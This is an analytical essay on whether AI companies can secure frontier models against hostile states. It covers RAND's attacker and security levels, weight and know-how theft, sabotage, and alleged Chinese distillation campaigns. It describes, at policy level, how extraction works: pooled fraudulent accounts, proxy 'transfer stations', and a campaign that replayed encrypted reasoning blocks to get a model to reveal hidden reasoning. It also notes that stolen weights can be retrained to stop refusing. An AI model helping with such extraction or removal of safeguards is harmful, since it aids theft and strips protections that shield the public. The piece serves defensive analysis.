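# Whether companies can govern frontier AI adequately against hostile states

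## Who governs frontier AI today, and who attacks it

Frontier AI systems are those that match or exceed the most capable systems available when they are built. A few companies build them. Most are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), and Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI trail them. These companies largely decide how well to guard a model, who can use it and when to release it. Foreign intelligence services have reasons to want what the companies hold. Researchers and officials, mainly in the United States, disagree about whether private companies should stay in charge of it.

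### Models and their weights

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights using enormous quantities of data, and by the end they encode nearly everything the model can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, supplies much of the vocabulary of this debate. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a finished model cost under half a cent for a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Those models are now several generations old, but weights are still worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it.

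Stealing a model's weights gives a spy more than stealing a product design does. A spy who obtains the drawings of a jet engine still needs the alloys, the factory and years of failed prototypes, whereas the weights are already the product of the model's training. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network that the weights fill) and computers to run it on, and may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft, and nobody can recall the copy. Most of the company's safeguards no longer apply, because monitoring and account bans happen on its own servers and a thief with the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

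A stolen model loses value as newer models overtake it. That matters a great deal to a state competing for economic advantage, but little to one that wants a working hacking tool this year. The argument applies only to models that companies keep closed, because weights published for anyone to download, as several Chinese developers do with theirs, don't need protection from theft.

### The parts of private governance

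Private governance is the set of rules, boards, contracts and voluntary commitments by which companies decide how to build, guard and release their models. Market discipline is the pressure that customers, investors, insurers, competitors and civil courts put on a company. The two overlap in customer contracts, but a company can have elaborate rules and face little outside pressure to follow them.

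The most visible part of company self-governance is the published safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company names capabilities it regards as dangerous, tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. RAND observes that companies often define the security side of that promise by the kind of attacker the model should withstand. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), also a RAND study, notes that these commitments are not legally binding, and that companies differ in how they assess capabilities, where they set the thresholds and which controls they intend to apply. A framework can direct a company's staff for as long as the leadership keeps it in force, but the leadership can rewrite it. Publishing the framework lets employees, journalists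 and customers compare the company's promises with its conduct.

The board of directors has the strongest legal powers inside a company. It can dismiss the chief executive, delay a release or insist on a larger security budget. Some developers have changed the usual structure so that these powers serve something besides shareholders' returns. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit, and a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses some of its directors. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's commercial arm. It is uncertain how much these arrangements can force a company to do under pressure. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff then threatened to leave, and within five days of his dismissal he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed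 him were leaving.

Outsiders can also influence how a company protects its models. A large customer can write audits, notice of breaches and damages into its contract, though usually to protect its own data rather than the model's weights. Investors can withhold money and, if they hold voting shares, replace directors. Insurers can require particular safeguards as a condition of cover, but this only influences companies that want the cover. Companies can also make voluntary commitments. In 2023, for example, leading American developers promised the White House that they would invest in protecting unreleased weights, including against their own employees, but there was no penalty for breaking the promise.

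### The law that already applies

Frontier AI companies answer to the same contract, employment, trade-secret and liability law as any other firm, and some rules apply to them specifically as AI developers. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. California requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. In China, companies must register public-facing generative AI services with the state internet regulator.

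The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states legislating in its absence. Federal security rules do bind a developer that sells to the government. Mitch and colleagues list an authorisation scheme for cloud services that agencies use, cybersecurity clauses for defence contractors, and requirements for anyone who handles classified information. These rules apply only to the government's data and the services it buys, so a developer can avoid them by not handling that data or selling those services.

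Congress may change these rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026); its sponsors are still deciding how far it should displace state law. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models, but divided control of Congress and the White House makes the scope and timing of any statute uncertain. For now, developers have many legal duties, but few of these specify which attackers they must be able to keep out.

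### RAND's ladder of attackers

Attackers range from amateurs to military intelligence agencies, and a defence that stops one may be useless against the other. RAND therefore sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and extends the scheme from model weights to know-how.

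| Attacker class | Size of the operation, roughly | Who mounts it | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security training, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers firing at random | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional with personal tools, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
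| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money and much better access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several trades, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities | SL5 |

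The budget ceiling rises tenfold between OC3 and OC4 and a hundredfold between OC4 and OC5. RAND also describes OC5 as having a thousand specialists whose expertise is "years ahead of the (public) state of the art", and who work with "state-level infrastructure and access developed over decades". They include programmers, people who recruit agents, and people who get into buildings. Their government can give them legal cover and intercept communications for them.

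Even the billion dollars understates what such a team can bring to an attack. A state that already has the tools and access pays only to aim them at a new target, which RAND notes costs much less than developing the attack from scratch. Comparing a company's security budget with the figure in the table therefore makes the company look better matched against the state than it is.

RAND's OC scale rates operations, not countries. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but that they reserve OC5 operations for a few targets. A company might therefore withstand a foreign service's routine operations for years and still lose its weights to the same service once they became a top priority. "Secure against hostile states" can mean secure against either level of operation, and people who disagree about whether companies can achieve it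 sometimes have different levels in mind.

RAND says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most operations of the matching class, but it is more cautious about SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations of its matching class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies may be unable to implement some measures at the upper levels without government help.

RAND based its classes of attacker on the literature and on interviews with 32 people, including government security specialists, security staff at frontier companies and independent experts. They rated how feasible 38 methods of attack would be for each class. Eight of the methods were rated probably infeasible for anyone below OC4 but feasible at OC4 or OC5, so states differ from criminal gangs in the methods available to them as well as in the effort they can make. The experts agreed much more closely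 about the weaker attackers than about the strong ones, and many state operations never become public. The ratings for weaker attackers draw on an extensive record of real break-ins, while those for the strongest depend more on informed judgement, which RAND suspects underestimates the attacker. RAND offers the levels as a way to calibrate defences, not as a formal standard.

### What a hostile state may want

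A hostile state may want a model's weights, which give it a working model at once. It may also want the know-how behind them or the model's outputs, or it may want to slow or stop the company's work. Each aim calls for a different defence, and a company can defend well against some but not others.

Know-how means the techniques that make a model better or cheaper, such as a network design, a way of cleaning data, or a method for training a finished model further. It can be more valuable than any single model. Across language models tested between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A state short of chips can therefore make up part of the shortfall by stealing ideas, and it can reuse a stolen technique in later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the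 example of training a model on human ratings of its answers. A state that had learned this method before publication would not have gained a model to run, but it could have improved every large language model it trained from then on.

A stolen training recipe, though, is of little use to someone without large computing resources, data and skilled engineers, except perhaps to sell to someone who has them. A company can confine its weights, which run to terabytes, to a few guarded servers, but know-how is harder to contain because an important idea may fit into a few sentences and sits in code, documents and the heads of everyone who works with it. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who unknowingly let something slip at a conference or a party. A company might reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its ideas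 at SL2 if it judges the weights to be the more likely target.

Outsiders can get a model's outputs without breaking in. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and passes on some of the teacher's abilities without access to its weights. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint safety body, uses "adversarial" only for covert or indirect collection by outsiders, often in breach of the developer's terms of use. How well this works depends partly on how many answers the outsiders can gather and how much computing power they have for training. The student may acquire an ability without any of the safety training that came with it.

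An attacker who harvests a model's answers poses as a customer, so securing the weights doesn't stop him. The developer has to distinguish him from a heavy user, who may send much the same questions. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of such harvesting. The accused are companies rather than intelligence services, which complicates any claim that the attacker is a state.

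The literature on AI security covers sabotage less than attackers' other aims. A state that is behind gains from delaying a rival even if it learns nothing. It could corrupt training data, spoil a long training run in ways that engineers take months to trace, or damage a data centre or its power supply. RAND names Iran's nuclear programme among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security. In the best-known of those breaches, the attackers used malicious software to wreck centrifuges and took nothing that mattered to them. Yet both RAND studies of attackers deal with theft and largely leave out what security specialists call integrity and availability (whether a system stays unaltered and keeps running).

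A high rating on RAND's scale therefore indicates only strong protection against theft. Many of the same measures would also hinder saboteurs, who need to get in too, but some may make sabotage more rewarding. RAND advises companies to keep their weights on a small number of closely watched systems, but an attacker gains more by destroying a copy when there are fewer of them.

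## The argument against relying on companies, and what "adequate" means

Critics of private governance don't need to show that AI companies are careless. Their argument concerns one kind of attacker, a foreign state that has made a company's model one of its top priorities. It has five premises:

1. Hostile states want frontier models, and the most capable of those states can mount OC5 operations to get them.
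2. If such an operation succeeded, it would do great harm to the public and not only to the company.
3. Companies cannot stop such operations alone.
4. Companies lack reason to try as hard as they could.
5. Some feasible alternative to private governance would do better.

If all five claims are true, governments should not leave the protection of frontier models to the companies that build them. The argument needs only one of its two claims about companies, because a company will lose its model if it either cannot keep a foreign intelligence service out or won't pay for defences that could. But the remedy depends on which claim is true. If companies could stop an OC5 operation but don't pay to do so, a government only has to make them pay. If they already do everything they can and still fail, they need help, because ordering them to do more would be pointless.

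The argument also needs each of its other premises. If hostile states keep their OC5 operations for other targets, AI companies face criminals and routine state hacking, as banks and chipmakers do, and the case for treating AI differently from other industries is much weaker. If a theft would hurt mainly the company, its shareholders and insurers can decide how much protection is worth buying, as they do for a drug formula. And if no feasible alternative would do better, companies may be the best guardians available, even if they are poor ones. Anyone who found that intolerable would have to argue for building such models more slowly or not at all. Wiblin suggests something close to this in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, where he says Congress could make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models.

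### Aschenbrenner's diagnosis and what others made of it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays in which he predicted superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, within the decade. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that the leading American developers guarded their secrets about as well as an ordinary start-up. He worried first about training methods, because companies were already inventing the ones that later models would depend on. Model weights would matter more once a model could do AI research itself. A state that stole such a model could use it to develop better ones, and the American lead would disappear.

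Part of the harm he has in mind is to safety. American developers with a lead of one or two years could stop and check a model that worried them, but if theft cut that lead to one or two months, they would be racing, and he expects they would take risks they'd otherwise refuse. Theft would therefore be harmful even if the thief never used the stolen model as a weapon.

Aschenbrenner thinks private companies probably could protect themselves against ordinary economic espionage, a concession that people who cite him often leave out. He points to trading firms that keep secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He also thought in 2024 that China was not yet making its greatest effort, so companies only had to improve faster than the spies did. But a security specialist whom he doesn't name told him that, with an all-out effort, China could probably still steal the weights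 even after a private company's crash programme, and that getting the probability below 10% would require something like a government project. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and much of the later argument rests on similar judgements.

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner concludes that the American government will take charge of building superintelligence. He presents this mainly as a forecast, and he admits that governments have poor incentives too. Later writers accepted much of his diagnosis but proposed a smaller role for government. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from before the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, argues that companies lack the government's "unique tools, authorities, and resources". It proposes a partnership with shared intelligence and voluntary guidance. It also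 warns that Chinese hackers might learn more about unreleased American models than American officials know, a worry Aschenbrenner doesn't stress.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the law require developers to disclose their safety tests and plans. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) objected that disclosure doesn't keep spies out. He thought a full Manhattan Project might be unnecessary, and proposed mandatory security rules that grow stricter with a model's risk. By November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, were calling the security of these companies a national security responsibility and "not a private business decision", and addressed their measures to the president. So people who agree that companies cannot cope alone still disagree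 about whether the state should advise them, regulate them or take over.

*Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) challenges the starting point of this argument, claiming that the way Aschenbrenner describes a coming contest between states helps to create it. If American officials treat AI as the decisive weapon, their Chinese counterparts have more reason to steal it. This is a fair warning about how governments should talk and plan, but it is less useful to a company whose model a foreign intelligence service already wants, because the company still has to keep that service out.

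### Incentive, capacity and authority problems

These writers disagree about the remedy partly because they have different failures in mind. A company has an incentive problem when it could protect its models better but doesn't find it worthwhile. Aschenbrenner imagines security measures that slow research by 10%. A company that adopts them alone falls behind its competitors, so each company waits for the others. He thinks the country would do better if they all accepted the delay, because research at 90% speed with its secrets safe is worth more than research at full speed with everything stolen.

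In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, thought existing incentives might bring companies to SL3 and a few of them to SL4, but very probably not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he acknowledged that this figure was uncertain. According to Arnold, opponents of regulation reply that companies already have strong reasons to be careful because they too fear Chinese domination and technical disaster. No doubt they do, but a company can fear a disaster and still not spend a third of its budget on preventing it while its competitors spend nothing.

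A government can address an incentive problem by imposing the same requirement on every competitor, making companies liable for thefts, or paying for part of the protection. A common requirement removes the disadvantage of going first against domestic rivals, but foreign competitors would still not be bound by the requirement.

More money doesn't solve a capacity problem, because the company lacks means that only states have. Aschenbrenner lists intrusive vetting of employees, the threat of prison for those who leak, military-grade protection of data centres, and what agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) know about attacks. Ladish adds the ability to test defences realistically. Companies normally hire people to try to break in, but those people can't lawfully do what a foreign service does, such as threatening employees or tampering with another firm's software. A company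 could spend heavily on reaching SL5 and have no good way to tell whether it had succeeded.

Companies can buy some of what they lack. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that they have been recruiting from American intelligence agencies. Former officers bring experience of how states attack, but hiring them doesn't give a company the power to intercept foreign communications or arrest anyone. The state has to use its own capabilities to provide whatever companies cannot buy. Fines would be useless here because they punish a company for failing at something it cannot do.

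An authority problem arises when a decision affects national security so heavily that a private company lacks the standing to make it alone. This can happen without any theft, and none of the five premises covers it. Aschenbrenner argues that no "random CEO" should have sole command of superintelligence, any more than of nuclear weapons. He says that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special boards of AI companies gave way when first tested. The remedy is to give a public body the decision, or at least a veto over it, because better security would not change who decides.

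The United States has not settled who holds that authority. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for the most capable models. According to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the order expressly rules out being read as authorising compulsory licensing. Yet that same month, two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days because of the US government (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the administration's unpublished framework as a de facto licensing system.

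### Two standards of adequacy

Whether companies can govern frontier AI "adequately" depends on what we compare them with. Under a fixed standard, a company is adequate if it reaches a set level of protection. SL5 is the natural choice if the worry is an all-out effort by a leading state. A fixed standard doesn't change with what is convenient, and it suits the premise that companies cannot stop OC5 operations, because that premise is about a particular level of attack.

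However, perhaps nobody can meet this standard yet. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights by one of the leaders of the SL5 Task Force, describes a cross-industry group of about 40 people who hope to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years. If SL5 is still a research goal, a company's failure to reach it is weak evidence of whether a government would have succeeded.

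Under the other, comparative standard, private governance is adequate if no feasible alternative would do better overall. The expected harm from any arrangement is *pL + C*, where *p* is the probability that a hostile state gets the model, *L* is the harm that would follow, and *C* is the harm the arrangement itself causes, including slower research and any abuse of the powers it creates. The best arrangement is the one with the lowest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 60% chance of losing its model and a state project has a 40% chance. Both would fail a strict fixed standard, but the state project is still the better choice if its *C* exceeds the company's by less than a fifth of *L*.

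Much of the disagreement is about *L*. Someone who expects superintelligence in a few years thinks *L* is enormous and will accept almost any sacrifice to reduce *p* a little, while someone who expects a stolen model to be a useful office tool will not. The comparative standard also gives credit for partial improvements. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that these matter even when a company remains vulnerable to the best state operations.

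Company governance has to be compared with alternatives that could exist. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz criticized what he called the nirvana approach, which measures a real institution against an ideal one. Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* notes that he was criticizing Kenneth Arrow, a fellow economist who had argued that private firms invest too little in research. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that a real government would invest the right amount. The claim that AI companies invest too little in security has the same form as Arrow's and is open to the same reply.

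The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) sets out three fallacies that Demsetz said the nirvana approach encourages, all of which can easily appear in arguments about AI. The first, that the grass is always greener, treats a company's failure as proof that the state would succeed. The American government lost 22 million personnel records to Chinese hackers, and Ladish, who favours heavy government involvement, says that handing it the whole problem would be a "recipe for disaster". The second, the free lunch, here means counting the benefits of security and forgetting the delay. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* expects protection against state attackers to slow safety research a lot, along with everything else. The third is to assume that people could be different, for instance that officials with control of frontier AI would be wiser than executives. Leicht, in *Locked Down*,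 thinks the state will step in whatever anyone says, and he fears that frontier AI will end up with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees".

A state project would also have to buy its equipment, so putting the government in charge would not by itself secure the supply chain. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, warns that a national effort using today's supply chain could bring Chinese back doors into its data centres, and that moving production home would take years.

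None of this justifies relying on companies. Demsetz's objection applies equally to defenses of them that imagine customers and insurers who can tell how secure a model is. The fixed standard is also still useful. If every feasible guardian would probably lose a model whose theft would be catastrophic, even the best of them may not be good enough, and not building the model should be considered as an alternative.

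### Four test cases

Suppose a company guards its models as well as a leading defence contractor guards a fighter aircraft, and a foreign service still gets in. This has happened to the contractors. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers obtained many of the plans for the American F-35 by breaking into less secure firms in its supply chain and working their way to others. The company looks inadequate by the SL5 standard, although one breach doesn't prove it, since even an SL5 system is only supposed to stop most OC5 operations. It may well look better when compared with the alternative. Defence contractors already work under government security rules, and Aschenbrenner suggests that a future AI project might be run much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or with Lockheed Martin, the maker of the F-35. If that is the alternative to relying on companies, the same theft might have happened under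 it.

Suppose a state steals a model six months before someone else releases an equally good one for free. The company has failed the fixed standard, which applies however long the secret would have lasted. On the comparative standard, the loss is six months' use of the model. Such an interval is plausible. A Mozilla estimate from September 2026, reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, put open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A security regime that slowed research by 10% would delay progress by six months over five years, so preventing one such theft might not be worth it. That judgement could change if the thief did something irreversible with the model in those six months, such as breaking into power grids, or stole every new model as it appeared and so never fell behind.

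The fixed standard is harder to apply to a company that publishes its weights on purpose, because RAND's levels cover only theft. The company could keep its unreleased models at SL5 and still make each finished one available to every government. If the model is dangerous, the failure lies in the decision to publish, which is an authority problem. The comparative standard can at least be applied, by judging whether a public body would have decided better after counting what researchers and small firms gain from open weights. The answer also depends on where the company is, since an American licensing office cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing an equivalent model.

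Finally, imagine a company with superb defences that sells access to a rival state. It passes the SL5 test, but the state gets much of what it wanted by paying for it. The company keeps the weights and can cut the customer off, but by then the customer may have used the model for months or distilled it. Market discipline may encourage the sale, because the rival state is a source of revenue. Something similar already happens with training data. Dagher (2026) reports in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American firms sell AI training data to Chinese developers, and he thinks policymakers could stop the sales under existing law. If a government could also stop sales of access to models, with only modest drawbacks, private governance would be inadequate by the comparative standard even though the company fully met the fixed one. But the government might prefer to approve the sale,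 as governments often do with arms exports, in which case government control would not have prevented it either.

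## What foreign states have tried to take from AI companies

The first two premises of the argument are factual claims that hostile states want frontier models and can mount OC5 operations to get them, and that a successful theft would do the public great harm. There is a good deal of public evidence about know-how and models' outputs, but very little about weights. The evidence also varies in how firmly it ties a state to what happened. A government may order a theft, reward someone who stole on his own initiative, or knowingly allow what its companies are doing. American officials tend to call all three foreign espionage, but only an ordered theft shows a state putting its own people and money into an attack.

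### Know-how

In the clearest case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese former Google engineer, on 14 counts, including economic espionage, on 29 January 2026. According to NOWnews' *黃仁勳防諜效應！矽谷AI公司如臨大敵 員工出門不敢穿公司衣*, prosecutors said that in 2022 and 2023 he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and AI supercomputers. During the same period he founded an AI company in China and applied to a Shanghai talent-recruitment programme.

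American law treats stealing a trade secret as economic espionage if the thief intends the theft to benefit a foreign government or knows that it will. The jury therefore didn't have to decide whether any Chinese official had asked for the files. His application to the talent programme is at least as consistent with hoping for a reward as with spying under orders. He also didn't need a state's resources, because he already worked for Google. RAND puts such insiders at OC3, two classes below the attacker in the first premise.

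The evidence of a state's involvement is weaker still in the OpenAI case. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company and a US permanent resident. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google* reports that investigators found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings, one of them with representatives of a foreign government. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors say they have no evidence that he acted for a foreign government. His lawyer points out in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* that he is charged under a federal law on recording, not with stealing trade secrets or being a foreign agent.

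Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, nevertheless brought up the case in a CNBC interview about foreign espionage. He said it "shows the lengths that people will go" to overtake the United States in AI or keep close to it (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*). Clayton may know things that prosecutors can't use in court. On the public evidence, though, this is an allegation against one employee whose motive nobody has established, and it shouldn't count as a state operation.

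Other attempts look more like the work of intelligence services. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's A.I. Giants Have Become Prize Targets for Spies* (2026), which drew on court records and more than 20 interviews, found that the threat comes from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). Key4biz recounts one incident in which a woman approached a Google AI engineer at a New York gym, saying she came from a town near his in California and shared his love of climbing. He declined dinner, ran into her near his hotel the next day and reported her. Google's security team later told him that she was very probably a spy, and a member of the team said that suspected approaches of this kind had nearly doubled in a year. These are the company's own suspicions, and they don't establish who sent the woman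 or whether similar approaches have worked on anyone else.

Hackers linked to governments targeted the technology sector more than any other between April 2025 and March 2026, and AI developers were among the most valuable targets, according to the security company CrowdStrike, as cited in Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială, noul front al spionajului*. North Koreans have also used false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies, which earns money for the regime and gives it access to the companies. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected CrowdStrike's assessment and said that Beijing opposes hacking.

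The most direct public claim about a state concerns chips rather than models. China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, has reportedly run a covert operation for at least two years to help Chinese companies obtain advanced AI chips and to gather intelligence on the industry. Ekonomist's *Çin'in gizli çip operasyonu deşifre oldu*, which summarises a New York Times report, adds that the team running the operation reports directly to the minister. If this is right, a leading intelligence service has made AI one of its top priorities, as the first premise supposes. But the operation's reported aim was to get round American export controls.

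How far the ministry directs particular deals is disputed. American officials believe that an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large quantities of Nvidia chips, is a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry calls the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Geekweek's *Odkrycia naukowe jako broń. Szpiedzy od wieków polują na wynalazki* reports that the evidence congressional staff saw raised doubts about whether a foreign intelligence service had directed events around Nvidia. It also quotes Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, who says that anyone who leaves the intelligence ministry out of the affair must assume it is incompetent. His suspicion is reasonable, but it is a judgement about how Chinese intelligence usually works and adds no evidence about this case.

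### Outputs

There is much more evidence about distillation, because companies can count the accounts that collect their models' answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

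Chinese AI firms allegedly buy premium subscriptions in bulk and spread their questions across pools of accounts. They send requests through proxies known as "transfer stations", which hide where the requests come from, and switch to another route when a developer blocks one. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some signs of this activity, such as accounts that run continuously and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limit.

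American developers' counts support the charge. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* reports that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later attributed 151 million messages in three months to Alibaba alone.

A developer can count the answers that leave its servers but can't see what the buyer does with them. The agencies say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable to train its Kimi K3 model, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Moonshot had denied in July that K3 came from distillation. The evidence that data was collected is therefore stronger than the evidence that it contributed to any particular Chinese model.

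The agencies say that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they don't say that the government ordered it. For *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but they don't instruct companies to distill American models. Chinese developers have also asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. They would be unlikely to ask this if the government had ordered the collection, although secret orders wouldn't appear in public documents.

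When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official. They are right that the technique is standard. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that OpenAI sells tools for distilling its models and that the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, used the technique to develop its open model Olmo 3. Elon Musk has admitted in court that xAI trained models on OpenAI's outputs.

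The American agencies accept that distillation is legitimate in itself. They object to distillers disguising their locations, evading safeguards and breaching companies' terms of use. But a breach of contract mainly wrongs the company. Distillation supports the second premise only if it also harms the public, most plausibly by giving a hostile state dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards.

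The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China claimed on 20 November 2026 that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Their joint investigation, described in the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), mainly examined why American businesses use Chinese open-weight models. The committees took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which would know little about how Chinese developers train their models. They also consulted frontier developers and received classified briefings. But their foreword cites federal investigations as evidence of the extraction, and the review drew on the September advisory, so the report adds less independent support for the claim than its confident wording suggests.

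A state or its agents can also use an American model for hostile purposes by becoming a customer, without stealing or copying it. According to Frudd, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the Iranian regime had used its models to track and target American warships, and that a Chinese-linked operation had used Claude to track Uyghurs in the Syrian army and try to recruit them as spies. The evidence for a state's involvement again comes from the company itself.

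OpenAI has published the most detailed account of defending against extraction. Its models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, and the company hides these steps from customers because they would be valuable for training a rival model. In July 2026 it detected a campaign to recover them, and people linked to Moonshot were at its centre. More than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI sends the hidden steps to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request. The attackers copied blocks from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt them. OpenAI doesn't know whether one group ran the whole campaign, and it gave no success rate.

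OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes tests of new safeguards using automated attackers. The attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the new ones. The success rate of attacks on reasoning in the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to ANI's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

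This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and patient human attackers may find methods that its automated ones missed. The 54.0% doesn't measure the success rate of the July campaign, which involved different attackers. The safeguards also protect only the hidden reasoning, so anyone who pays can still collect the final answers.

How well hiding a model's reasoning protects against copying depends on the ability being copied. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested several ways of protecting a teacher model's outputs. Removing the reasoning steps cut the student model's mathematical performance from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not affect its code generation. In an experiment on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on exact reasoning and another on what ordinary customers see. The copy trained on exact reasoning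 usually did better at first, but after further training it kept its lead only when it could use the most computing power, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. Hiding the reasoning may therefore protect programming skills, which matter a great deal for hacking, less than mathematical ones.

### Weights, and what silence shows

Reuters reported around 1 October 2026 that few thefts of model weights are known. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has written to five AI companies about the matter. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, suggested in December that it "seems entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, which he said would give it more extensive access to frontier models than the American government has. He offered no evidence and claimed only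 that it was possible. It is hard to judge how much the small number of known cases counts against his suggestion, because companies can report only the thefts they notice.

A lack of reported thefts is good evidence that none has happened only if thefts usually become public. Let *p* be the probability someone gave to a theft before considering the lack of reports, and *d* the probability that a theft would have become public by now. Given no reports, the probability of a theft should fall to *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). Someone who began at 50% should drop to about 17% if *d* is 80%, but only to about 44% if *d* is 20%.

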